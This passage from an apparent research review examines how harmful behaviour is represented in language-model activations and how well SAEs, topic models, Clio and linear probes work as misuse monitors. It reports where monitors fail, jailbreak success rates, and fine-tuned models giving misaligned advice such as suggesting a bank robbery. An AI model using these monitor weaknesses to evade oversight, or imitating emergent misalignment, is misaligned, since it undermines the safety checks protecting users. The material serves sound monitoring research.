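Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and scored each latent as a detector of the feature whose direction it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest among the SAEs, with an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had more than a million labelled examples, and nobody would have that many for fraud. The SAEs, however, were scored only on features that some latent had matched. There were four times as many features as latents, so the SAEs' average left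 out at least three-quarters of the features, and a monitor could need any of them.

The matching-pursuit SAE again had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved and its latents got worse, so it was exploiting the overlap without finding the features. Matryoshka SAEs were still the best detectors when the trees were six levels deep. These results agree with those from real models, which is some evidence that the artificial data is realistic. Chanin used the same data as the ground truth in the audit of SAE benchmarks. But the standard scores treat each latent separately, so they do not show whether an SAE preserves the links between parents and children.

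The SAEs in this benchmark are deliberately too small to represent every feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that large enough SAEs will recover both parents and children, so parents lost to absorption should reappear as the dictionary grows. The supporting proof covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. So far, absorption in language-model SAEs has grown with dictionary size, but the theory could still hold for larger dictionaries than those tested. Size alone may not be enough, since in Plascencia's artificial data even SAEs with more latents than features recovered few of the features.

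## Hierarchical topic models for features and conversations

A topic model is a statistical method that finds recurring themes in a collection of documents without any labels. Hierarchical topic models also arrange the themes in a tree, so they offer another way to get a hierarchy from the latents of an SAE. Researchers could look at which latents tend to appear in the same conversations instead of comparing latents token by token. The parts for this exist, but a search found no published work that combines them. The closest tool in use is Clio, which Anthropic built to sort conversations with its model Claude into a hierarchy, but Clio works on text rather than latents.

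### From a flat list of topics to a tree

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It treats a topic as a probability distribution over words and a document as a mixture of topics. To generate a document, LDA first draws the document's topic proportions, such as 70% fraud and 30% banking. For each word, it then picks a topic with those probabilities and picks a word from that topic. Fitting LDA means working backwards from the words to the topics and proportions that probably produced them. LDA doesn't name the topics, so people label them by their most probable words. It also doesn't relate the topics to each other, so the result is a flat list.

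Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007), in *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies*, put a topic at every node of a tree and let each document follow one path down from the root. At each node, the document either takes a branch that earlier documents took or starts a new one. If m earlier documents have passed through the node, and m_k of them took branch k, the probabilities are

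P(branch k) = m_k / (γ + m)

P(new branch) = γ / (γ + m)

Branches that already hold more documents are more likely to receive new ones, and a larger γ produces more branches. The name comes from a story in which customers choose a table in a restaurant, and a card on the table sends them to another restaurant the next evening.

Suppose γ is 1, the tree has two levels below the root, and the first document is a phishing email. There are no branches yet, so the email starts one at each level. We can call them "fraud" and "phishing", although the method doesn't produce names. The second document is a fake invoice. At the root, it takes the fraud branch or starts a new one, each with probability 1/2. At the fraud node, it takes the phishing branch or starts a new one, again with probability 1/2 each. Suppose it takes the fraud branch and then starts a new branch, "invoices". The third document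 is a question about travel.

| Path | Second document | Third document |
|---|---|---|
| fraud → phishing | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 |
| fraud → invoices | – | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 |
| fraud → new branch | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 |
| new branch → new branch | 1/2 | 1/3 |

These probabilities don't yet take the words into account. To place the travel question, the method multiplies each one by the probability of the question's words on that path. If the words are ten times as probable on a new main branch as on any path under fraud, the probability of a new main branch rises from 33% to 83%.

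The whole arrangement, with two frauds on separate sub-branches and the travel question elsewhere, has a prior probability of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. This probability doesn't depend on the order in which the documents arrive, so the fitting algorithm can remove one document at a time, treat it as the last to arrive, and choose its path again given all the others.

Once a document has a path, each of its words comes from one of the topics along it. In the phishing email, "the" might come from the root, "payment" from the fraud topic and "password" from the phishing topic. Every path includes the root, so the root topic fits best when it holds words that are common in all documents. Topics further down are on the paths of fewer documents, so they are more specialised. Blei and colleagues fitted the model to 536 abstracts from a computer science journal and got a tree of 25 topics. The root topic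 contained words such as "the" and "of", and the topics on the next level matched some of the main areas of computer science.

Every document on the phishing path is also on the fraud path, so the sets of documents nest by construction, but the topics themselves do not. A parent topic holds the vocabulary that its children's documents share, and each child holds what is left over, much like the step from parent to child in Park and colleagues' geometry. Blei and colleagues stress that the parent is not a summary of its children. The shared vocabulary need not correspond to an is-a relation. The shape of the tree also depends on settings that the analyst chooses, such as how concentrated each topic should be on a few words.

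### Letting a document use several branches

If each document follows one path through the tree, all its content has to fit a single sequence of topics. In *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, Paisley, Wang and colleagues (2012) give the example of a sports website's article about an injured player and a medical journal's article about a sports injury. Both contain words about sport and medicine, and neither field is part of the other. A tree with single paths has to put medicine under sport for the first article and sport under medicine for the second, or else create a blended topic. Medical words then appear in several places, and each copy of the topic is learned from fewer documents. If each of ten themes could combine with any other, the tree's second level would need up to 90 nodes, one for each ordered pair.

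Deeper trees would give each document more topics, but the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth, so researchers usually stop at three levels. The root mostly collects common words, which leaves two topics for the document's content.

The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process keeps one tree for the whole collection but gives each document its own weights on the branches. Write G for the shared weights at a node and G_d for those of document d. Then

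G_d ~ DP(βG)

where DP stands for a Dirichlet process, a random way of drawing one set of weights from another. The document's weights equal the shared ones on average, and a larger β keeps them closer. If the main branches have shared weights of 0.5 for fraud, 0.2 for impersonation and 0.3 for travel, a phishing email might have 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Each word then follows its own path down the tree by these weights and stops at some node. The email can now draw on both fraud and impersonation, and neither has to be under the other.

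Paisley and colleagues also developed a fitting method that processes large collections in small batches, and ran it on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and 2.7 million Wikipedia pages. These collections are closer in size to a chatbot's traffic than a few hundred abstracts are. A document can belong to several branches, but the topics still form a tree, so each topic has only one parent, whereas a concept in formal concept analysis can have several.

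### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

An SAE describes an activation as a sum of a few latents, in roughly the way that LDA describes a document as a mixture of a few topics. In work first posted in November 2025, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, turn this resemblance into a derivation. They start from document embeddings, the vectors that a model computes for whole documents, and suppose that each embedding D is a sum of many contributions:

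D = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + noise

For each contribution, their continuous topic model picks a topic in the document's proportions, a direction w close to that topic's typical direction, and a random strength s. They then ask which topic strengths are most probable for a given embedding. The answer minimises

(1/2σ²)‖D − Wa‖² + β‖a‖₁

where the columns of W are the topic directions, a holds the total strength of each topic, σ² is the variance of the noise, and β controls how quickly large strengths become improbable. Multiplying by 2σ² gives the standard SAE loss, with a sparsity weight of λ = 2σ²β. On this view, the sparsity penalty expresses a prior belief that the total strength is small.

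The derivation assumes that each document has very many tiny contributions, that all contributions from one topic point in the same direction, and that the strengths of different topics are independent. It is also looser than the paper's title suggests, because one step treats κ, which describes how much activity a document has, as large, but the penalty takes exactly this form only when κ is 1. For Top-K SAEs, Girrbach and Akata replace the penalty with a fixed number of active topics and describe the result as an approximation.

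The most important assumption for nested concepts is independence, which implies that a strong phishing topic carries no information about the fraud topic, even though phishing is always fraud. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that their derivation covers only SAEs with independent features. They suggest Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs could lead to hierarchical topic models, but leave this to future work.

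An SAE has thousands of latents, far more than the topics people usually want. Girrbach and Akata therefore estimate which words go with each latent and represent the latent by the weighted average of those words' embeddings. They then group similar latents with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters. A merged topic's word probabilities are the averages of its latents' word probabilities, weighted by how active each latent is. For example, suppose "password" has a probability of 0.20 for a phishing latent and 0.04 for a login-problem latent that is three times as active. Its probability in the merged topic is (0.20 + 3 × 0.04)/4 = 0.08.

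Merging doesn't change the SAE, so the same latents can yield 50 topics or 500 without retraining. The result is a two-level hierarchy, with topics above latents. Repeating the merge with different numbers of topics would add levels, but they might not nest, because two latents grouped together at one setting can be in different groups at another. The merge also groups latents by similar vocabulary, so it could put phishing together with ordinary login problems, as in the example.

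The merged topics are easy to interpret. In one test, a language model had to pick out the intruder from a list of five words from one topic and one word from another. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. Across five text collections, with 50 topics, the language model found the intruder in 54% of trials for the merged topics and 45% for the best of eight other topic models. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. One of the other models had more varied topics at every setting, but its topics became much less coherent as their number grew. These tests do not measure how many documents about a topic the model would miss.

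### Themes and steering directions

Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are themes that combine to explain an embedding, not directions for steering a model one latent at a time. This fits earlier reports that SAEs steer models poorly. But their derivation supports the conclusion only weakly, because it concerns how embeddings arise, not what a language model does when someone adds a direction to its activations.

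Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, tested steering with whole topics. They ran documents through the language model Gemma 2 9B and a public SAE with about 16,000 latents, and fitted LDA and two other flat topic models with latents in place of words. For each topic, they steered the model with the sum of its latents' directions, weighted by importance. A judge picked the most on-topic text from equal numbers of steered and unsteered ones. With the LDA version, the judge chose a steered text in 84–99% of cases, depending on the collection, compared with 50% expected by chance. Directions built from all of a topic's latents had more effect than those built from the top one, five or ten.

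Zheng and colleagues found that steering made text less natural to the original model, as measured by higher perplexity. Perplexity rose from about 6.2 without steering to 7.5–8.9 at a medium strength and 11–20 at the highest, and 80% of the wins came from medium strength or above. The results still suggest a narrower version of Girrbach and Akata's claim, that single latents work poorly for steering but weighted groups of them can work.

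### A tree over latents

Combining the two lines of work would mean treating each conversation as a document and its active latents as the words, then fitting one of the tree models. Zheng and colleagues already provide the first step. They count a latent each time its activation on a token exceeds the 80th percentile of its usual active values, and use a language model to remove latents that have no clear meaning or only concern grammar. The cut-off could make soft absorption worse, because a fraud latent that weakens on the most blatant phishing emails might fall below it and not be counted at all.

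Work with flat topic models shows that latents can serve as a vocabulary. In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) trained SAEs on document embeddings from three collections and compared LDA on latents with LDA on words. They matched the resulting topics to the labels people had given the documents. The table shows F1 scores pooled over all documents, with the scores for latents averaged over 12 SAE settings.

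| Collection | LDA on words | LDA on latents | Best of five newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Reuters news | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Latents improved results a great deal on newsgroup posts but made them slightly worse on news, where a document can have several labels and some labels are much more common than others. When all labels counted equally, latents did slightly better on news too (0.21 against 0.20).

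The latents that were best for finding topics were often not the easiest to describe. On the newsgroup posts, raising the number of active latents per document from 8 to 32 improved F1 from 0.56 to 0.66, but the share of latents whose descriptions reliably predicted when they were active fell from 35% to 14%. Removing the latents that failed this test generally made the topics worse. Joh and Yu therefore use all the latents to find topics and only the well-described ones to explain them. A monitor could do the same, since a latent without a good description may still help detect fraud.

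A tree over latents might partly compensate for absorption, because a conversation's place depends on all of its active latents. Suppose the tree has two equally popular branches, with these probabilities for four latents:

| Latent | Fraud branch | Banking help branch |
|---|---|---|
| fraud | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| urgency | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| bank | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| account balance | 0.10 | 0.44 |

In a phishing conversation, the urgency latent activates twice and the bank latent once, but the fraud latent does not activate because it has been absorbed. The conversation has a probability of 0.30² × 0.20 = 0.018 under the fraud branch and 0.05² × 0.50 = 0.00125 under the other branch. Ignoring the chance of a new branch, the conversation still has a 94% probability of belonging under fraud.

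Topic models group conversations by which concepts occur together, and a person who commits fraud and a person who reports it may use many of the same concepts. A fraud victim who urgently asks for help with a bank account could therefore be grouped with people who commit fraud. Conversely, if conversations about romance scams and fake invoices share few latents, they could end up on separate main branches, with no node for fraud as a whole.

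The probabilities are also too extreme. LDA and its relatives treat each activation of a latent as separate evidence, but a latent that is active on one token is often active on the next for the same reason. If each latent in the example were counted ten times, the probability of fraud would rise to almost 100%, even though the repeats add no information. Testing such a tree would therefore require labelled conversations, including harmless ones on the same subjects.

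### Clio and its successor

Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) to find patterns in how people use Claude, including misuse that nobody had anticipated. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Clio turns the answers into embeddings and groups them with k-means, and a language model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio then combines the groups into broader ones, using k-means and prompts to a language model, and repeats this until thousands of groups fall under a few dozen categories. An analyst can start from a category such as writing assistance and work down to the narrower groups within it. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

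Anthropic used Clio to find several networks of accounts that were breaking its rules. In one, many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation violated the rules, but together they showed a coordinated attempt to produce spam. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Staff reviewed the suspicious groups before removing accounts, and Anthropic took no automatic action based on Clio alone.

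Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a version of Claude rate how concerning each conversation was. The average rating in each group had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. Where the two disagreed, the classifiers often missed translations of explicit content, and they flagged harmless job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The correlation is between group averages, so agreement on single conversations could be much lower. The comparison also depends on Claude's ratings being correct.

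In the main accuracy test, Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics in the right top-level category, compared with 5% for guessing. These conversations were generated from a ready-made hierarchy of categories, so they were probably easier to sort than real ones. Even with 94% accuracy, a category for a rare harm could contain mostly harmless conversations. Suppose one of 20 categories is a kind of misuse that makes up 100 of 100,000 conversations. If the errors were spread evenly, that category would contain about 94 of the 100, along with some 300 harmless conversations. Tamkin and colleagues do not report what share of misuse Clio finds or how often it wrongly flags harmless conversations. They warn that Clio is unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

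Tamkin and colleagues also do not test whether the hierarchy helps. The spam network stood out as a large low-level cluster, so an analyst might have found it in a flat list sorted by size. K-means puts each conversation in exactly one cluster, so Clio has the same restriction as a tree with single paths. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio handles conversations with several subjects less well, and that it may put clusters in the wrong part of the hierarchy.

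Such errors seem to matter less for broad statistics. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used Clio to match conversations to occupations. Matching whole groups of conversations gave similar results to matching them one by one, for example on how much each type of occupation uses AI.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 it let three outside research groups design their own studies with it. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that poorly worded questions can produce misleading categories. To protect privacy, the researchers saw only the final categories, which made such mistakes hard to catch. They first tested their questions on a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on real traffic with Claude. When a study turned up categories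 of misuse, Anthropic passed the aggregated data to its safety team.

Clio and Anthropic Insights analyze text rather than activations, so they avoid absorption and splitting, and a language model can use the context to tell a fraudster from a victim. But they depend on what the conversation reveals. If Claude internally represented a request as fraudulent and the text gave no sign of it, the summary would describe an ordinary request, and the mistake would carry into every higher level of the hierarchy.

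## How harmful behaviour appears in activations and how well flat probes detect it

A monitor for harmful behaviour would be easiest to build if the model represented "harm" as a parent category of fraud, weapons and hate speech, the way it represents "animal" as a parent of "bird", because one direction would then cover every kind of harm. Experiments have found a strong direction that many kinds of harm share, but at least one risk does not seem to share it, and the direction depends on how researchers extract it. Ordinary linear probes detect harm without any hierarchy, so a hierarchical monitor needs to achieve lower error rates than they do.

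### Fifty-five kinds of harm and one direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, data theft, weapons and racial hate. Each probe learned to tell ten harmful prompts of one kind from ten harmless instructions, using the output of the attention blocks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes averaged 0.90 accuracy on held-out data, and no kind of harm was clearly harder to detect than the rest.

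To see how many directions the probes really used, the researchers put the 55 weight vectors side by side in a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. They defined the effective rank as the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

It was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, so a single direction accounts for nearly all of the 55 vectors.

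In the geometry of Park and colleagues, each kind of harm would be represented by the sum of a shared vector p and a vector specific to that kind. If the specific vectors are equally long and at right angles to p and to each other, an effective rank of 1 requires p to be at least 4.3 times as long as each of them. Any two probes would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 or more, so the probes for scams and weapons would be almost the same.

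The design could produce this result even if the model had no general concept of harm. All the harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so every probe could pick up anything that distinguishes Alpaca from the harmful prompts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found such a difference with another set of harmful prompts, which all ended in a full stop, while most Alpaca instructions didn't. A classifier that looked only at the final punctuation separated the two sets almost perfectly. Training a probe to distinguish scams from weapons, instead of scams from everyday instructions, would reveal more about how the model represents specific kinds of harm.

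Shah and colleagues also looked for intermediate categories between "harm" and its 55 kinds. They grouped the weight vectors with k-means and compared the groups with the broader categories in their dataset. Agreement averaged 0.0003 across layers and peaked at 0.07, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 is expected by chance. Related kinds of harm were therefore no closer together than unrelated ones. A single direction plus noise explains these results at least as well as a hierarchy with "harm" as the parent of the 55 kinds.

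When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what remained, accuracy was still about 0.87. But each probe used only 20 prompts in a space of thousands of dimensions, where many directions can separate the same two groups. If tokens from one prompt ended up in both the training and test data, the accuracies of both the original and new probes are also too high.

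The probes did much worse on new data. The researchers combined the 55 probes by taking the highest score and tested them on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark and 100 school maths problems. Average accuracy fell to 0.65 (guessing would give 0.5), mainly because probes in the early and late layers missed too many harmful requests. This is a poor result, since harmful requests should be easy to tell apart from maths problems.

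The shared direction affects Llama's behaviour. An automated jailbreak, which searches for wordings that make a model ignore its rules, succeeded in 94% of cases without steering and in 50% when the researchers steered the model away from the direction. On Qwen2-7B, the jailbreak succeeded every time with or without steering.

### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset, sometimes changes a model far more broadly than the data suggests. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If a single feature caused it, that feature would be a good candidate for the parent of many kinds of misbehaviour in a concept hierarchy.

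In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for such a feature with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and took the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that most increased misaligned answers while leaving the model coherent.

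The strongest is the "toxic persona" latent. It responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Its average activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the standard test found any misaligned answers. This would make it a useful early warning about a model, but the averages cover 44 questions, so they don't show how well the latent would flag a single conversation.

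Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, such as sarcastic bad advice and sarcastic characters in fiction. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with a satire latent did produce falsehoods. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the effect of any single latent. The ten latents' directions were more alike than those of random latents, so they could be siblings under some general "bad character" concept. The toxic persona latent could be the parent of the other nine only if it were active whenever any of them is. Steering cannot test this, because the experimenter sets the activations.

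In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They chose about 30 latents per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misbehaviour, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when used for steering. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a latent for "evil assistant" jailbreaks produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering with random latents that had also shifted during fine-tuning had almost no effect, so steering in general doesn't explain the result.

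These latents don't look like a single parent concept either. The three strongest in Gemma 2 each made the model answer the same question differently, one with megalomania, one with rigid rules about gender, and one with calls for mass mobilisation. Vetter and colleagues also steered misaligned models away from the latents they had found. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering away from the latent that best caused misalignment did not consistently remove it across the three kinds of fine-tuning data. A monitor that tracked only the strongest persona latent could therefore miss misalignment that comes from another one.

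### Unsafe actions without harmful words

AI agents can do damage with messages that contain nothing offensive. For example, an agent asked only to check an invoice might pay it, sending the right amount to the right vendor. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) call this unsafe tool use, to distinguish it from harmful content, which is visible in the text of a request or an action.

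The dataset for isolating unsafe tool use contains 180 pairs of agent transcripts from an existing benchmark. The messages and the final action are identical in each pair, but in the unsafe version the description of the tool the agent calls is missing information. In one pair, the agent logs into Twitter for a user. The safe version of the tool has parameters named "username" and "password", while the unsafe version names them "u" and "p" without describing them, so nothing shows which one should receive the password. The dataset for harmful content contains 258 pairs in which an agent faces the same situation and produces something harmful in one version but not the other.

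The researchers first tested three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards' own scores ranked harmful content above the safe version in more than 70% of pairs, but were no better than chance on tool use. A direction in the guards' activations, fitted on other pairs, ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to 54%, so the direction doesn't just respond to an incomplete description.

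The cosine between the tool-use direction and the harmful-content direction was close to zero through most layers. Instability doesn't explain this, since two estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. If the two directions shared a large common part, as the 55 probes did, their cosine would be clearly positive.

This is evidence against a single root called "harm", but it concerns an unusual hazard. Many people wouldn't count a poorly described parameter as harm, and the direction may instead represent poor tool documentation. Payment fraud or data theft by an agent could still share a direction with harmful text.

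Directions fitted on one risk also ranked pairs from the other less accurately. The two sets of pairs came from different benchmarks, which could explain the drop, so Jiao and Anderson repeated the comparison within a single benchmark, using 250 cases of unsafe tool use, 69 of harmful content and 503 harmless transcripts. They first removed the direction that separates all unsafe cases from harmless ones, so that a probe for one risk would not work on the other merely because both are unsafe. They then measured AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). Each probe scored 0.75–0.78 on its own risk and 0.30–0.37 on the other.

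Removing the shared direction can by itself produce scores below 0.5, so such scores are not strong evidence of separation. If the researchers estimated this direction from averages, as they did elsewhere in the paper, it is a weighted average of d₁ and d₂, the average differences between each kind of unsafe case and the harmless ones. Removing it leaves remainders of d₁ and d₂ whose weighted average is zero. The remainders therefore point in opposite directions, and a probe for one risk will rank cases of the other below harmless ones. The same would happen if the two risks were children of a common parent, so this test cannot rule out a parent.

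A linear probe can cover two unrelated directions by putting weight on both. Jiao and Anderson trained one on Qwen3-4B activations, using labelled transcripts from six benchmarks. Its F1, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, was 80.7, compared with 62.3 for the best guard model. Half of the probe's response to tool use came from 23 of the 2,560 dimensions, and these contributed only 11% of its response to harmful content. The training labels marked each transcript only as safe or unsafe, so the probe learned to cover both risks without any hierarchy.

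When the researchers tested each benchmark with a probe trained on the other five, the average score fell to 62.6, barely above the best guard's 61.1 on the same data. The score on the benchmark that supplied the tool-use pairs fell from 77.5 to 41.7. A flat probe's performance therefore depends heavily on being trained on examples of the risk it is meant to detect.

Ordinary harmful text is easier to detect. SIREN, an earlier detector from the same group, uses linear probes to choose informative units in every layer and passes their activations to a small neural network. After training on data from seven benchmarks, it reached an average F1 of 86.7 on them, compared with 83.4 for a guard model built on the same underlying model, Qwen3-4B (Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*).

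### How extraction changes the direction

Even the direction for plain harmful requests is not unique. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions in 12 small models from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and in the four chat models compared two ways of turning a prompt into one vector. One takes the activation at the last token before the reply, and the other takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens. The two methods gave directions 73° apart on average, a cosine of about 0.29, even with the same prompts and layer.

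Both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.91, even on vectors extracted with the other direction's method. Removing the last-token direction from the activations barely changed detection with the largest values.

The angle doesn't prove that the model represents harm twice, because keeping the largest value in each dimension creates a vector that the model may never have computed. If one token has the activation (3, 0) and another has (0, 3), the result is (3, 3), which points in a different direction from both. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two directions are views of one feature or belong to separate features. Either way, anyone who compares a fraud direction with a harm direction has to extract both in the same way for the angle between them to mean much.

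Within one method, a single direction held most of the information. After Llorente-Saguer removed that direction and fitted a new one, the average AUROC fell to 0.60 for the largest values and 0.78 for the last token. Shah and colleagues' accuracy hardly fell in the same kind of test, perhaps because they tested on the same narrow dataset, while Llorente-Saguer included prompts from other sources.

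The study also shows why AUROC alone is a poor guide to a monitor's performance. The best directions had an average AUROC of 0.982 but caught 80% of harmful requests at a false alarm rate of 1%. A simpler method had an AUROC only 0.007 lower and caught 71%. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, the best directions would catch about 80 and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Among guard models on the same test, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% and WildGuard more than 99%, but ShieldGemma caught only 30% despite an AUROC of 0.94.

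### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Another flat monitor is a classifier that reads SAE latents instead of the activation itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared such classifiers with ordinary ones on many datasets, including under difficult conditions chosen because latents might have an advantage there. It found that the advantages reported in earlier work disappeared against stronger baselines. The latent classifiers performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data, and the latents failed to represent complex concepts. Classifiers built on sparser SAEs also performed worse.

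One reason is that an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a classifier that reads only the latents cannot use the information the SAE loses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* adds that even perfect latents might help only a little. It also mentions a result on safety data that is more favourable to SAEs, in which a classifier using all the latents over several tokens was compared with ordinary probes. Those probes read only one token, so the extra tokens could explain the difference.

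The persona studies instead used SAEs to discover concepts. Nobody had labelled examples of a "toxic persona" before the search began, so there was no data to train a probe on. Wang and colleagues report that they found useful hypotheses faster with the SAE than with simpler methods. This supports the view of Peng and colleagues that SAEs are better at discovering concepts than at detecting known ones.

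### Probes against the model's own refusals

Chat models already refuse many harmful requests, so a monitor is useful mainly if it catches those the model would answer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this on 15 open models with 38 monitors that read activations. These monitors were nearly perfect on ordinary test data, so the main test used 1,712 harmful prompts disguised by slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wording, and 536 harmless prompts containing violent-sounding words or the same jailbreak wording.

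They treated each model's refusals as a monitor's alarms. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The table shows the median results. Latent Guard, a published monitor, compares an activation with the average harmful and average harmless activations.

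| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | Reply | 32% |
| Latent Guard | Activation at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe | Activation at the end of the request | 31% |
| Small neural network | Activation at the end of the request | 36% |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 40% |
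| Latent Guard | Activation just before the reply | 44% |

The probe on the model's activations did no better overall than the sentence-embedding classifier, which was trained on the same 2,000 examples of each class. But the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher on prompts wrapped in persuasive arguments, so activations contain some information about harm that this text classifier missed.

The 44% in the last row is the best result, but it seems to come from a different kind of information. Just before the reply, the activation also reflects whether the model is about to refuse. To measure this, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the probability that A's monitor gives a higher score to a prompt A refused than to one A answered, and let π_BA be the same for B. They computed

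Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both monitors rank the prompts the same way, they cannot both match their own model's refusals. If π_AB is 0.7, then π_BA is 0.3 and Π is 0. If each monitor instead matches its own model's refusals with a probability of 0.7, Π is 0.4.

On a separate set of prompts collected for this purpose, Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, compared with 0.45 for the probability that the model's first word opens a refusal. On the disguised prompts, monitors with a Π of 0.18 or less caught at most 3 percentage points more than the refusals did, while those with a Π of 0.25 or more caught 4 to 10 points more. The monitors that improved most on the refusals were thus the ones that tracked refusal most closely. Such a monitor helps little when a model is entirely willing to answer a harmful request.

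Some of the extra catches also involved no failure by the model. The study counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained one of a list of phrases. In a check of 135 harmful prompts counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or watered-down answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

A monitor that catches no more harmful prompts than the model's refusals do could still be useful if it catches different ones, since a developer could use both. The comparison at equal false alarm rates doesn't measure whether they catch different prompts. Using both would produce more false alarms than using either alone, so a fair test would compare the combination with a single monitor that has the same false alarm rate as the combination.

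### Harmless requests that sound harmful

"How can I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about software, but it shares most of its words with a question about killing a person. The XSTest benchmark has 250 such harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones that use the same alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses XSTest to train probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

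On XSTest, the probes clearly did more than detect particular words. Their AUROC on unseen types of prompt was 0.15–0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. On new prompts from two other collections, the advantage varied more, from 0.03 to 0.20 depending on the model. The new prompts included 1,319 from OR-Bench that sound harmful but that the benchmark's makers had screened as safe. The probes flagged 29–42% of these as harmful.

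Such prompts are probably rare in everyday use, so the overall false alarm rate would be much lower. But the people who write them, such as nurses asking about overdoses or bank staff asking how phishing works, would often trigger false alarms. Automated moderation decided which OR-Bench prompts were safe, so a few of the prompts counted as false alarms may actually be harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm.

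Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after developers train the model further, applying each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17–35°, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Larger rotations can reduce detection more. In Gemma 3, Llorente-Saguer found that the harm direction rotated by 73° between the base model and the chat model. The base model's direction then caught only 18% of harmful requests at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 75% for the chat model's own direction.

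### Harmful requests and harmful answers

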